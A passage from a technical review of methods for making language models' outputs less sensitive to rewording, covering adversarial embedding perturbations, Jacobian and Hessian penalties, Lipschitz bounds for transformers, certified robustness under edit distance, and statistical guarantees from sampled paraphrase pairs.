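Either penalty alone produces nearly all of the large gain on RTE, so that gain is weak evidence that smoothness in particular helps. The gain on MNLI is much smaller, but most of it comes from the smoothness penalty. On the GLUE leaderboard of December 2019, an entry that combined SMART with training on several tasks scored 89.9, just ahead of the 89.7 scored by T5, a Google model about thirty times as large.

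Most of these results measure accuracy on ordinary test questions. The closest to a robustness test was a set of deliberately difficult inference questions, on which RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%. Jiang and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

### A perturbation meant to act as a paraphrase

Fu and Barez tried to make the search resemble paraphrasing more closely. They started from latent adversarial training (LAT), which adds a perturbation δ to the vectors passing between two of the model's layers. LAT fixes the maximum length of δ and looks for the direction that raises the loss most. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), fixes the permitted change in loss and looks for the longest δ:

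maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |ℓ(δ) − ℓ(0)| ≤ ε

Here ℓ(δ) is the ordinary training loss on a reference reply with δ applied. The constraint is meant to preserve the request's meaning, since a good reply should be about equally probable after the request is paraphrased.

They wanted long perturbations because bad paraphrases seemed to lie far from the original. In Llama-2-13b-chat, they took the vector for the last token of each prompt at the 20th of 40 layers. The distance from a request to its worst paraphrase was larger, on average, than the distance between two paraphrases of the same request. The distance to the worst paraphrase also had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the loss of quality. The comparison of averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because paraphrases from the same generator may resemble one another more than they resemble what a user wrote.

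The search alternates between updating δ and updating a multiplier that sets how much a constraint violation counts. The first update increases the length of δ while keeping the violation small. The second raises the multiplier when the loss exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. After several rounds, the trainer freezes δ and adjusts the model to make the reference reply more probable with δ in place. Some examples skip the search and serve as ordinary training data.

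The constraint is a doubtful test of whether a perturbation preserves meaning. "Paris" is the right reply to a question about France's capital and to one about its largest city, so a perturbation could turn one question into the other without changing the loss. More seriously, a paraphrase that the model answers badly makes a good reply less probable, so a strict limit on the loss would exclude the very paraphrases LAP is supposed to imitate.

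Fu and Barez tested the method on the hundred paraphrased requests they had used to measure sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o-mini judged how likely each reply was to be better than GPT-4's reply to the original wording. The table gives this win rate as a percentage, both averaged over the paraphrases and for the worst paraphrase of each request.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, worst | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, worst |
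|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 13.75 | 1.77 | 12.38 | 1.64 |
| Penalty on divergence between paraphrases | 11.64 | 3.09 | 10.50 | 1.00 |
| LAT | 14.98 | 2.04 | 12.06 | 1.38 |
| LAP | 15.48 | 1.99 | 14.05 | 1.59 |

LAP had the best average for both models, but in the worst case another method did better on each. On Llama-3-8B, a penalty on real paraphrases did best in the worst case but lost nearly four points on average. Fu and Barez claim that LAP improves the worst case by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The upper figure comes from a test of Llama-2-13B on 40 requests, where four points amount to fewer than two requests.

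Chance could explain much of this. The models picked tokens at random, and a second table in the same paper lists LAP's worst-case score on Llama-3-8B as 4.98 instead of 1.99. That difference is larger than almost all the differences between methods. In the second table, the worst-case score also fell to 1.56 when Fu and Barez removed the constraint, which would support the constraint if the scores were more stable.

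LAP may improve replies without making their quality more consistent across paraphrases. When Fu and Barez followed it with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, its average win rate was 31.5%, compared with 24.6% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by the same step. The worst-case rates were almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.8%, and the gap between the best and worst paraphrases was ten points wider with LAP. This fits the training objective, which raises the probability of a good reply under a perturbation but does not compare the outputs for two inputs. LAP had little effect on general ability, with average scores on six standard tests rising by 0.6 points for Llama-3-8B and falling by 0.4 for Mistral.

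### Penalising the derivatives

For a region as small as SMART's, the derivatives at the prompt itself nearly determine the result of the search. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these derivatives. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

so the output moves by at most about ‖J‖·‖δ‖, as *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) sets out for image classifiers. If ‖J‖ is the spectral norm, it is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, and so a local version of the Lipschitz constant. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to work with and never smaller. If one direction has a stretch of 3 and a perpendicular direction has a stretch of 4, the spectral norm is 4 and the Frobenius norm is √(9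 + 16) = 5.

The Jacobian penalty adds λ‖J‖²_F to the task loss. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, show that the penalised loss is an approximate upper bound on the loss under the worst small perturbation. They tested this on handwritten digits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of robustness methods, notes that such penalties usually take less computation than training against attacks but may protect less against targeted attacks.

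Computing the whole Jacobian of a language model is impractical. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with 4,096 dimensions per token and a vocabulary of 128,000, it has

100 × 4,096 × 128,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁰ entries

At two bytes each, the derivatives would take up about 105 gigabytes for one prompt and one predicted token. Computing them by the usual method would also take 128,000 backward passes, because each pass starts from a single output.

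A random projection avoids this. Draw a vector v with one random entry per output, where the entries are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of vᵢvₖ is then 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise, so

E‖vᵀJ‖² = E[vᵀJJᵀv] = Σᵢₖ E[vᵢvₖ](JJᵀ)ᵢₖ = Σᵢ (JJᵀ)ᵢᵢ = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ‖J‖²_F

The penalty can be estimated without computing J itself. If z is the vector of outputs, vᵀz is a single number, and its gradient with respect to the embeddings is vᵀJ. One backward pass therefore gives vᵀJ, a vector of 409,600 entries whose squared length estimates the penalty. Training on this estimate also requires differentiating the squared length with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through the first backward pass.

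An estimate from one projection can be far off. In the example with stretches of 3 and 4, a single estimate using normally distributed entries averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 26. The relative error shrinks when many directions contribute. With a thousand equal stretches, the standard deviation is about 4.5% of the average. The trainer can also average several projections, which requires a backward pass for each.

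The designer must also choose which outputs to differentiate. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a penalty on the Jacobian of the logits also suppresses changes that have no effect on the generated text.

### JacHess

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the penalty from the logits to the vectors at every layer. They also penalised the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slopes change. If the Jacobian is small at a point, the output is flat there, and a small Hessian keeps it flat for some distance around that point. Each coordinate of a layer's output has its own Hessian, so their method, JacHess, samples a few coordinates per layer and estimates the norms by random projection.

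JacHess was tested by fine-tuning BERT, three sizes of Meta's OPT and Llama-2-7B on eight GLUE tasks. The experiments used at most 10,000 examples from the largest tasks and five runs for each result. JacHess worked better when it alternated between ordinary training and regularisation on 1,000 separate unlabelled examples. The table gives this version's average score across the tasks. All the methods except ordinary fine-tuning used unlabelled examples.

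| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extra language-model training | Jacobian of the logits | JacHess without the Hessian | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 89.5 |

JacHess scored highest for every model, beating ordinary fine-tuning by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Most of this advantage depends on the Hessian term, because the Jacobian penalty did little by itself. When applied to the logits, it added at most one point and slightly lowered Llama 2's score. When applied to every layer, it did worse for all five models than ordinary continued training on the unlabelled text. The reported scores may also be somewhat too high, since Jukić and Šnajder compared settings on the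 same GLUE development questions they used for the main results.

The regularised models' confidence was also more accurate. For Llama 2, the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.167 to 0.089. Scores also held up better on data from a different source. When Llama 2 learned to recognise paraphrases from one GLUE dataset and then faced the other, its score rose from 74.1 to 78.7 in one direction and from 79.0 to 86.1 in the other. (This is skill at labelling paraphrases, which doesn't imply that the model gives the same answer to both.)

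Regularisation made training about 22% longer at the usual ratio of one unlabelled example to ten training examples, and 3.2 times as long when there were equal numbers of each.

### Restraining only the harmful directions

A penalty on the whole Jacobian reduces every kind of sensitivity, including the sensitivity that lets a model distinguish one question from another. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, propose penalising it only in the directions in which the loss rises. Their method takes K steps of a worst-case search. At step t, with the perturbation at δₜ, it finds the direction uₜ in which the loss rises fastest, and the penalty is

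(1/K) Σₜ ‖J(x + δₜ)uₜ‖²

with a stop-gradient on uₜ.

Suppose a model stretches perturbations by a factor of 1 in the direction the search follows and by 10 in a perpendicular direction. A limit of 1 on the whole Jacobian rules this model out, but a limit of 1 along the search direction allows it. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that, in general, every model that meets the limit on the whole Jacobian also meets the directional limit, and that some models meet only the directional limit when the search directions do not cover the whole space. The best model under the directional limit is therefore at least as accurate on unperturbed inputs as the best model under the whole-Jacobian limit. The proof does not establish whether training would find that model.

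This freedom is limited. The search follows the gradient Jᵀg, where g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the example, if the loss depended at all on the outputs that react ten times as strongly, J would magnify that dependence tenfold and turn the search towards them. The large sensitivity goes unpenalised only if the loss doesn't depend on those outputs. That is harmless when the loss measures everything that matters. But if a rewording changed something the overseer cared about and the loss didn't measure, this penalty wouldn't reduce the change, but a penalty on the whole Jacobian would.

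The paper is purely theoretical, and its perturbations represent shocks to an environment that several AI agents share, such as a sudden rise in demand for a resource, rather than changes of wording. One way to adapt the idea to text would be to replace the search direction with the difference between the embeddings of a word and its synonym, so that the penalty acted only on sensitivity to that substitution.

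### Embedding balls and real paraphrases

A user can submit only text, and almost none of the points in these balls correspond to any text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000 embeddings in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and no token corresponds to the points between them. In BERT, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, the farthest corner of SMART's cube is about 0.0003 from a token's embedding, and another word's embedding is likely to be much farther away. The penalty therefore trains the model on inputs it will never receive. It can affect the model's response to real wordings only because the same weights process both.

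Real paraphrases are much farther from the original text than learned perturbations are. Fu and Barez measured distances of roughly 10 to 35 in Llama-2-13b-chat. Their learned perturbations for Llama-3-8B reached a length of only about 0.35 in eight search steps, and grew at nearly the same rate whether the tolerance on the loss was 0.01 or 0.10. The number of steps therefore seems to have limited the length more than the constraint on meaning did. The comparison is rough because the models differ and their vectors may have different scales, but scale alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

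At such distances, derivatives at the prompt may not predict the output for a paraphrase. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))) is a steep sigmoid centred on 0.5. If two paraphrases sit at x = 0 and x = 1, the slope at both points is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a Jacobian penalty there is practically zero. Yet the output is almost exactly 0 for one paraphrase and almost exactly 1 for the other, because nearly all the change happens near x = 0.5, where the slope reaches 25. Like the largest ratio over sampled pairs, the largest derivative at the training points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Bounds on the weights can give an upper bound, which has to hold for every input.

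Many paraphrases also differ in length from the original. Counting words as tokens, "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" has four and "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" has ten. With 4,096 dimensions per token, the first is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions and the second a point in a space of 40,960, so no perturbation of one, however large, can produce the other. Even when the length stays the same, moving a word from the beginning to the end changes the embeddings at many positions. Fu and Barez measured distances between the vectors for the last token, which are the same size for every prompt. But smoothness from that point onwards constrains only the later layers. The earlier layers can still map two paraphrases to distant vectors, a gap that Balasundaram and colleagues' theorem also leaves open.

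A ball large enough to reach some paraphrases might also contain opposites, which would bring back the problem that embedding distances have with negation.

Some robustness to embedding changes seems to carry over to text. Jukić and Šnajder tested this by replacing random tokens with a marker for unknown words. Replacing a fifth of the tokens lowered Llama 2's average score by 8.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 6.6 with JacHess. OPT-125M lost 8.1 and 3.5 points. OPT-6.7B lost 5.7 points with either method, so its JacHess version scored higher on the altered text only because it had scored higher on the original text. The test also removes information, which a paraphrase shouldn't do.

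Defences against jailbreaks also test whether small changes to embeddings can stand in for changes of text, because trainers can prepare a model on perturbed embeddings and then attack it with real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a term to this training that makes the embedding matrix's singular values, or stretch factors in different directions, more alike. The resulting Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models resisted jailbreaks significantly better, while Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-3.1 and Gemma models did about as well as before. In some models, therefore, the arrangement of token embeddings may affect how well small changes to them stand in for changes of text. Resisting jailbreaks is also a narrower goal than responding similarly to every wording of a prompt, since a model can resist by refusing more often.

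### Correcting a systematic shift

All of these penalties are designed to make the output move less. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that the average direction of the movement also matters and takes less computation to fix. In a nonlinear network, random perturbations of a prompt often shift the average output, because the upward and downward movements don't cancel out. For example, a common component of neural networks outputs the larger of its input and zero. At an input of 0 it outputs 0, but if the input is equally likely to become +1 or −1, the output is 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. Zhou and colleagues call this shift perturbation-induced bias and find it in a large proportion of the features they examined in a language model.

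For a module whose Lipschitz constant is γ, they derive a limit on how far its output can move. With probability at least 1 − φ, no output for any of m prompts changes by more than

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

Here n is the number of input coordinates, c is the most that any one of them can change, and C is the largest bias across the prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small Lipschitz constant is not enough when the bias is large.

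The formula doesn't really support that conclusion. With the usual straight-line distance, a perturbation has a length of at most c√n, so a module with Lipschitz constant γ has a bias of at most γc√n. For 100 prompts and φ = 0.05, the second term is about four times that bound. Reducing γ far enough therefore removes the bias as well. A second version of the limit, C + √(Vm/φ), supports the conclusion better because it uses the variance V of the output change instead of a Lipschitz constant. A shift that is the same for every perturbation has no variance, so it appears entirely in C. In practice, the random part of the movement may also be far below its theoretical limit, leaving the bias as the larger part.

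Their simplest remedy subtracts a constant b from an output and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Finding b requires pairs of clean and perturbed prompts, but not the correct answers to them. The method assumes that the model already does well on the clean prompts. Suppose a model answers yes when a logit is above zero, and perturbations lower that logit by 0.6 on average. For a question whose correct answer is yes, the logit is 0.4 on the clean prompt and −0.2 on the perturbed one, so the model's answer changes to no. For a question whose correct answer is no, the logit falls from −1.0 to −1.6. Setting b to −0.5 raises every logit by 0.5, which gives 0.9 and 0.3 for the first question and −0.5 and −1.1 for the second, so all four answers are right.

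The logits for the clean and perturbed versions are still 0.6 apart, because the correction adds the same constant to both. It moves the decision threshold but doesn't change the Lipschitz constant of the logits. Whether it helps also depends on the logits of the other questions. If the second question had started at −0.3, raising its logit by 0.5 would have made the model wrong on the clean version. Zhou and colleagues observed cases in which a correction can help, others in which it can't, and others in which perturbations improve accuracy without any correction.

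Their experiments use classification tasks on base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, with 200 perturbations for each of 200 examples per task. The perturbations are changes of format, typing errors, added markup and invisible or lookalike characters. These are closer to random noise than paraphrases are. They kept only tasks on which the model scored at least 70% on clean prompts and lost more than a point under perturbation, so the experiments leave out tasks where the model was already robust. In all of these tasks, the first token of the reply decides the answer. In a longer reply, one constant per logit would have to work for every token.

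## Bounding sensitivity through the weights

Sampled pairs and derivatives give only a lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant. An overseer needs an upper bound to rule out bad behaviour on untested prompts, and can compute one from the weights because they determine the output for every possible input.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) cites a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for simple networks without attention. This means that no known method can compute it in a reasonable time for every large network. Researchers therefore use an upper bound, which is easy to compute but can be far above the exact value.

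### Multiplying the layers

If one layer at most triples distances and the next at most doubles them, the two together multiply distances by at most six. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers therefore gives a bound for the whole network. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Software estimates this norm by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose to a random vector until the vector lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most.

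The product grows quickly. For 24 layers with a constant of 3 each, it is 3²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹. The true constant may be far smaller, because it equals the product only if each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose that odd-numbered layers triple horizontal distances and divide vertical ones by three, while even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers then cancels out, so the whole network has a constant of 1, but the bound is still about 2.8 × 10¹¹.

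A transformer adds each block's output to its input, so a block with Lipschitz constant L contributes a factor of 1 + L to the bound rather than L. For 24 blocks with a constant of 3, the bound is 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

### Why attention has no constant of its own

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the network's sensitivity only if every constant is finite, and Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite constant. For each token, this kind of attention scores every token by taking the dot product of their vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

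This example uses three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and leaves out the learned matrices. All the first token's scores are zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token's number moves slightly away from 0, the weights shift towards s or −s, and the output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no fixed K is large enough for every s.

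The proof depends on s being free to grow without limit. In practice, transformers rescale each token's vector before attention, which keeps its length below some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that a finite constant then exists. For masked attention, the kind in which a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, they prove that the constant for one attention head is at most

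√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, A is the matrix that produces the scores, and V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging. For long prompts the bound grows as √n, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies it by about ten. Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs on which the constant itself grows at that rate, in which one token sits far from a tight cluster of all the others.

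Results on real text were less extreme. On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, the local constants of BERT's attention layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so a text 100 times longer would have a constant about three times larger. But in the trained version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the constants sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the model's vectors had larger magnitudes in longer texts.

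Another bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it grows exponentially with R². With the sizes that Castin and colleagues report for BERT and GPT-2, the exponential factor would be roughly e²⁰⁰ (about 10⁸⁷) or more.

Kim and colleagues proposed changing attention instead. Their version scores tokens by the distance between their vectors, and it has a finite Lipschitz constant however large the vectors are. The bound still grows with the number of tokens, n, in proportion to √n log n under Euclidean distance.

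### Capping the weights during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) chose a limit on the weight matrices before training and enforced it after every step. With a penalty, the weights could still exceed the limit if that lowered the task loss enough.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, mattered a good deal. With AdamW, the usual choice, a single update can have a large spectral norm. With a newer optimiser called Muon, the norm of each update is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction λη at each step, then becomes a strict limit. A matrix with norm w ends the step with a norm of at most

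w(1 − λη) + η

With weight decay λ, a matrix whose norm starts below 1/λ stays below it, because at 1/λ the decay removes as much from the norm as an update can add. For λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. At a norm of 10 with a learning rate of 0.02, an update adds at most 0.02 and weight decay removes 0.02.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the weights. The simplest effective one, spectral normalisation, divides the whole matrix by its largest stretch factor, which also shrinks directions that were not causing a problem. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks large factors. It replaces each stretch factor x with x − αx³, then the result y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 falls by 2.7%, while a factor of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. The method calculates the α needed to offset the largest possible Muon update.

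Across 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small language models, Muon gave both lower losses and lower bounds than AdamW. In one comparison, two image classifiers were both about 45% accurate, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound stayed more accurate when an attacker altered the pixels.

The transformers needed other changes too. Newhouse and colleagues removed the layers that rescale vectors, limited the size of the token embeddings, and divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual. They also replaced the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average:

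(23/24) × input + (1/24) × block output

The 24 is the number of such connections in their larger model. A block with a constant of 1 now leaves the overall bound unchanged instead of doubling it. If all 24 blocks each had a constant of 3, the bound would be about 6.8, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for plain addition.

A model with two million parameters predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy while keeping its Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a standard baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

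The larger model had 145 million parameters and was trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a bound | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Weight norms capped at 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
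| LipsFormer, an earlier design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with a bound of 10 lost nearly half of the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

Most of that number comes from attention. Its bound depends on the product of two vector lengths, and without rescaling, only the earlier layers limit those lengths. With a cap of 16, each block could in theory make the vectors several times longer. A rough calculation from the paper's formulas suggests that the last attention layer alone contributes a factor of around 10⁴⁰.

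Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in the capped model's internal vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline's. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore probably far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴, though a single batch cannot prove it. The capped models also trained stably without the usual rescaling, whereas the same design without caps failed to train. This stability is useful, but it has little to do with how the model responds to reworded prompts.

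Newhouse and colleagues capped each matrix's largest stretch factor, but they saved time by estimating that factor in two steps, and some weights exceeded the cap by about 10%. Anyone relying on such a bound should therefore calculate it from the finished weights rather than from the cap.

### From logits to probabilities

These bounds limit changes in the logits, but an overseer cares about probabilities. Softmax converts logits into probabilities, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 under all the standard ways of measuring distance between vectors. If no logit changes by more than 0.2, then no token's probability changes by more than 0.1. Once a logit can change by 2, the bound is no longer useful to the overseer, because a probability can never change by more than 1 anyway.

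In Newhouse and colleagues' model, swapping one token for another can move its embedding by as much as 2 on the scale they use, so a bound of 10 allows the logits to change by 20. For logits, that scale is a root mean square over the whole vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens, one logit could change by 224 while the root mean square changed by only 1. The bound therefore limits any single probability only if the two inputs are within about 0.0009 of each other.

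A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ usefully limits the change in output only when two inputs are within about 10⁻²⁶⁶ of each other. The 16-bit number formats that language models commonly use cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁰. The bound is therefore valid, but it places no useful limit on how much the outputs can differ for any two different prompts.

Dividing all the logits by a large number is also an easy way to get a small constant. The most likely token stays the same, so deterministic decoding is unaffected, but the probabilities become nearly equal. An answer is protected when the gap between its logit and the next highest one is large relative to the constant.

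### Newer designs

Two papers from May 2026 examine the connection between Muon and weight norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses the weight-decay limit to cap every layer throughout training, then multiplies the caps to get a bound that a trainer can compute in advance. With a cap of 10, however, a 24-layer network would have a bound of 10²⁴. *Muown* found that spectral norms kept growing under ordinary Muon in a transformer with 500 million parameters, and that the growth stopped when the lengths of the matrices' rows were held fixed. Fixing the row lengths keeps individual matrices under control, which is useful for stable training, but it doesn't by itself give a good bound for the whole model.

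Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, avoid the growth with depth by changing the layers. Their version of the multilayer perceptron computes

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b)

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero and τ is at most 2/‖W‖². In one dimension, with W = 3, b = 0 and τ = 2/9, the output has a slope of 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. Adding the same term without τ would give a slope of 10 on the positive side. Because each layer subtracts a limited amount instead of adding, its constant never exceeds 1, however large W is, and neither does the constant of a stack of such layers. The attention layers work similarly.

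Furuya and colleagues prove that these transformers can approximate any function in a broad class with the same limits on sensitivity. A good language model may not belong to that class, since a single word can completely change what should come next.

The constant of 1 also applies only when one token's vector changes and the rest of the context stays fixed. When the context changes, the constant is finite but can be larger. The distance between two contexts is the average distance that the vectors must move to turn one collection into the other, which allows contexts of different lengths to be compared. But, as with edit distance, changing one token barely moves a long context, so a tight limit would make it hard for a single "not" to change the answer.

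### Certificates for edited text

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure changes to the text itself using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, produces certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer cannot change within a given number of edits.

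The classifiers are tiny. Each one turns characters into vectors, applies a single layer to every run of five or ten neighbouring characters, adds up the results, and computes a score for each label. The Lipschitz constant G for the gap between two labels' scores is at most the product of three numbers:

- **Embeddings:** the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors, which is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
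- **Middle layer:** the sum of the norms of its matrices, one for each position in the run, because an edited character appears in several runs.
- **Final layer:** the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

If the chosen label leads its nearest rival by 2.7 and G is 1, three edits might reverse the order but two can't, so the certificate covers two edits. Computing it takes one run of the classifier, whereas checking every possible edit means running it on tens of thousands of variants.

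Training normally produces a G too large for any useful certificate, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. The table gives results on four datasets for the classifier version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Certified accuracy counts only texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

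| Dataset | Accuracy | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The third column comes from trying every edit, so the gap between it and the fourth shows how much the certificates miss. On AG-News, more than a third of the texts that no single edit could break went uncertified. An older method that tracks the possible range of each internal number certified 61.5% of the film reviews for one edit, nearly twice as many as LipsLev, but it took as long as trying every edit and couldn't handle two edits. LipsLev was about 900 to 165,000 times faster than these two alternatives, depending on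 the dataset and the version of the classifier. Its certificates hold with certainty, while those from random smoothing hold only with very high probability.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried the approach closest to a smoothness penalty, adding λG to the task loss instead of fixing G. These are the results for one version of the classifier on SST-2:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | G |
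|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| λ = 0.01 | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
| Every layer divided by its constant | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The lighter penalties greatly reduced G, but almost no texts were certified. The heaviest penalty produced a classifier close to one that always gives the same label, which would score 55.7%. Bungert and colleagues' theorem about image classifiers predicts the same outcome for a very heavy penalty. One likely reason for the poor results is that a certificate depends on the ratio of the score gap to G. Shrinking the final layer's weights tenfold reduces both by the same factor, so it lowers the penalty without certifying any more texts.

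The experiment tried only three penalty weights, and one between 0.01 and 0.1 might have done better. Dividing by the constants does not look very successful here either, because a classifier that ignored its input would have a certified accuracy of 55.7% for any number of edits, far above the 7.2% in the last row. Certified accuracy therefore means little unless ordinary accuracy is well above that of a constant answer.

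Extending the method to language models would be hard. Changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits the text, so a single edit may replace several embeddings. Attention would then need a finite Lipschitz constant under edit distance, not just vector distance.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover some edits that change the meaning and miss most paraphrases. One edit turns "It is not worth seeing" into "It is now worth seeing", so a classifier certified for one edit on either sentence must give both the same sentiment. A paraphrase is usually too many edits away to be covered. Bounds on embeddings have a similar gap, because Newhouse and colleagues' version compares prompts position by position, so one added word can count as a large change. Using either kind of bound for paraphrases would first require showing that paraphrases are close together in the distance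 it uses, and most of them are not.

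## What a low penalty guarantees

A bound computed from the weights covers every prompt but is usually too loose to be useful. A low penalty on sampled paraphrases is much easier to achieve, but it guarantees less because it measures sensitivity only on the sampled pairs. An overseer wants to know about other pairs and about the replies users see.

### A single pair of prompts

If the total variation distance (TV) between the reply distributions for two prompts is at most ε, then by definition the probability of any behaviour, such as refusal, differs by at most ε between the two prompts. The same limit applies to average scores if a judge scores each reply from 0 to 1.

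A small total variation (TV) distance means that a change of wording can only slightly alter the probability of any behaviour, including behaviours nobody has thought to test for, so the overseer doesn't have to decide in advance which ones matter.

The guarantee is weak for rare behaviours, because a rewording can make a dangerous reply a hundred times more likely with a TV of only about 0.01. If a model always refuses one wording, a TV of 0.01 still allows it to comply with a rewording 1% of the time. A user who sent the rewording 100 times would then have a 63% chance of at least one compliant reply.

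### The average and the worst pair

This guarantee requires a limit on the TV for the pair in question, but a trainer usually has only an average over sampled pairs. Suppose that 10,000 independent held-out pairs have a mean TV of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average when every measurement lies between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence,

true mean ≤ 0.01 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.022

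Markov's inequality then limits the share of pairs with a large TV. A TV of 0.5, for example, is enough to lower the probability of a refusal from 100% to 50%. If a share q of pairs had a TV of at least 0.5, they would contribute at least 0.5q to the mean, so q can be at most 0.022/0.5, or 4.4%.

Counting the pairs with large differences gives a much better limit on how common they are. If none of the 10,000 pairs had a TV of 0.5 or more, the true share of such pairs would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. A trainer should therefore report the number of large differences as well as the average.

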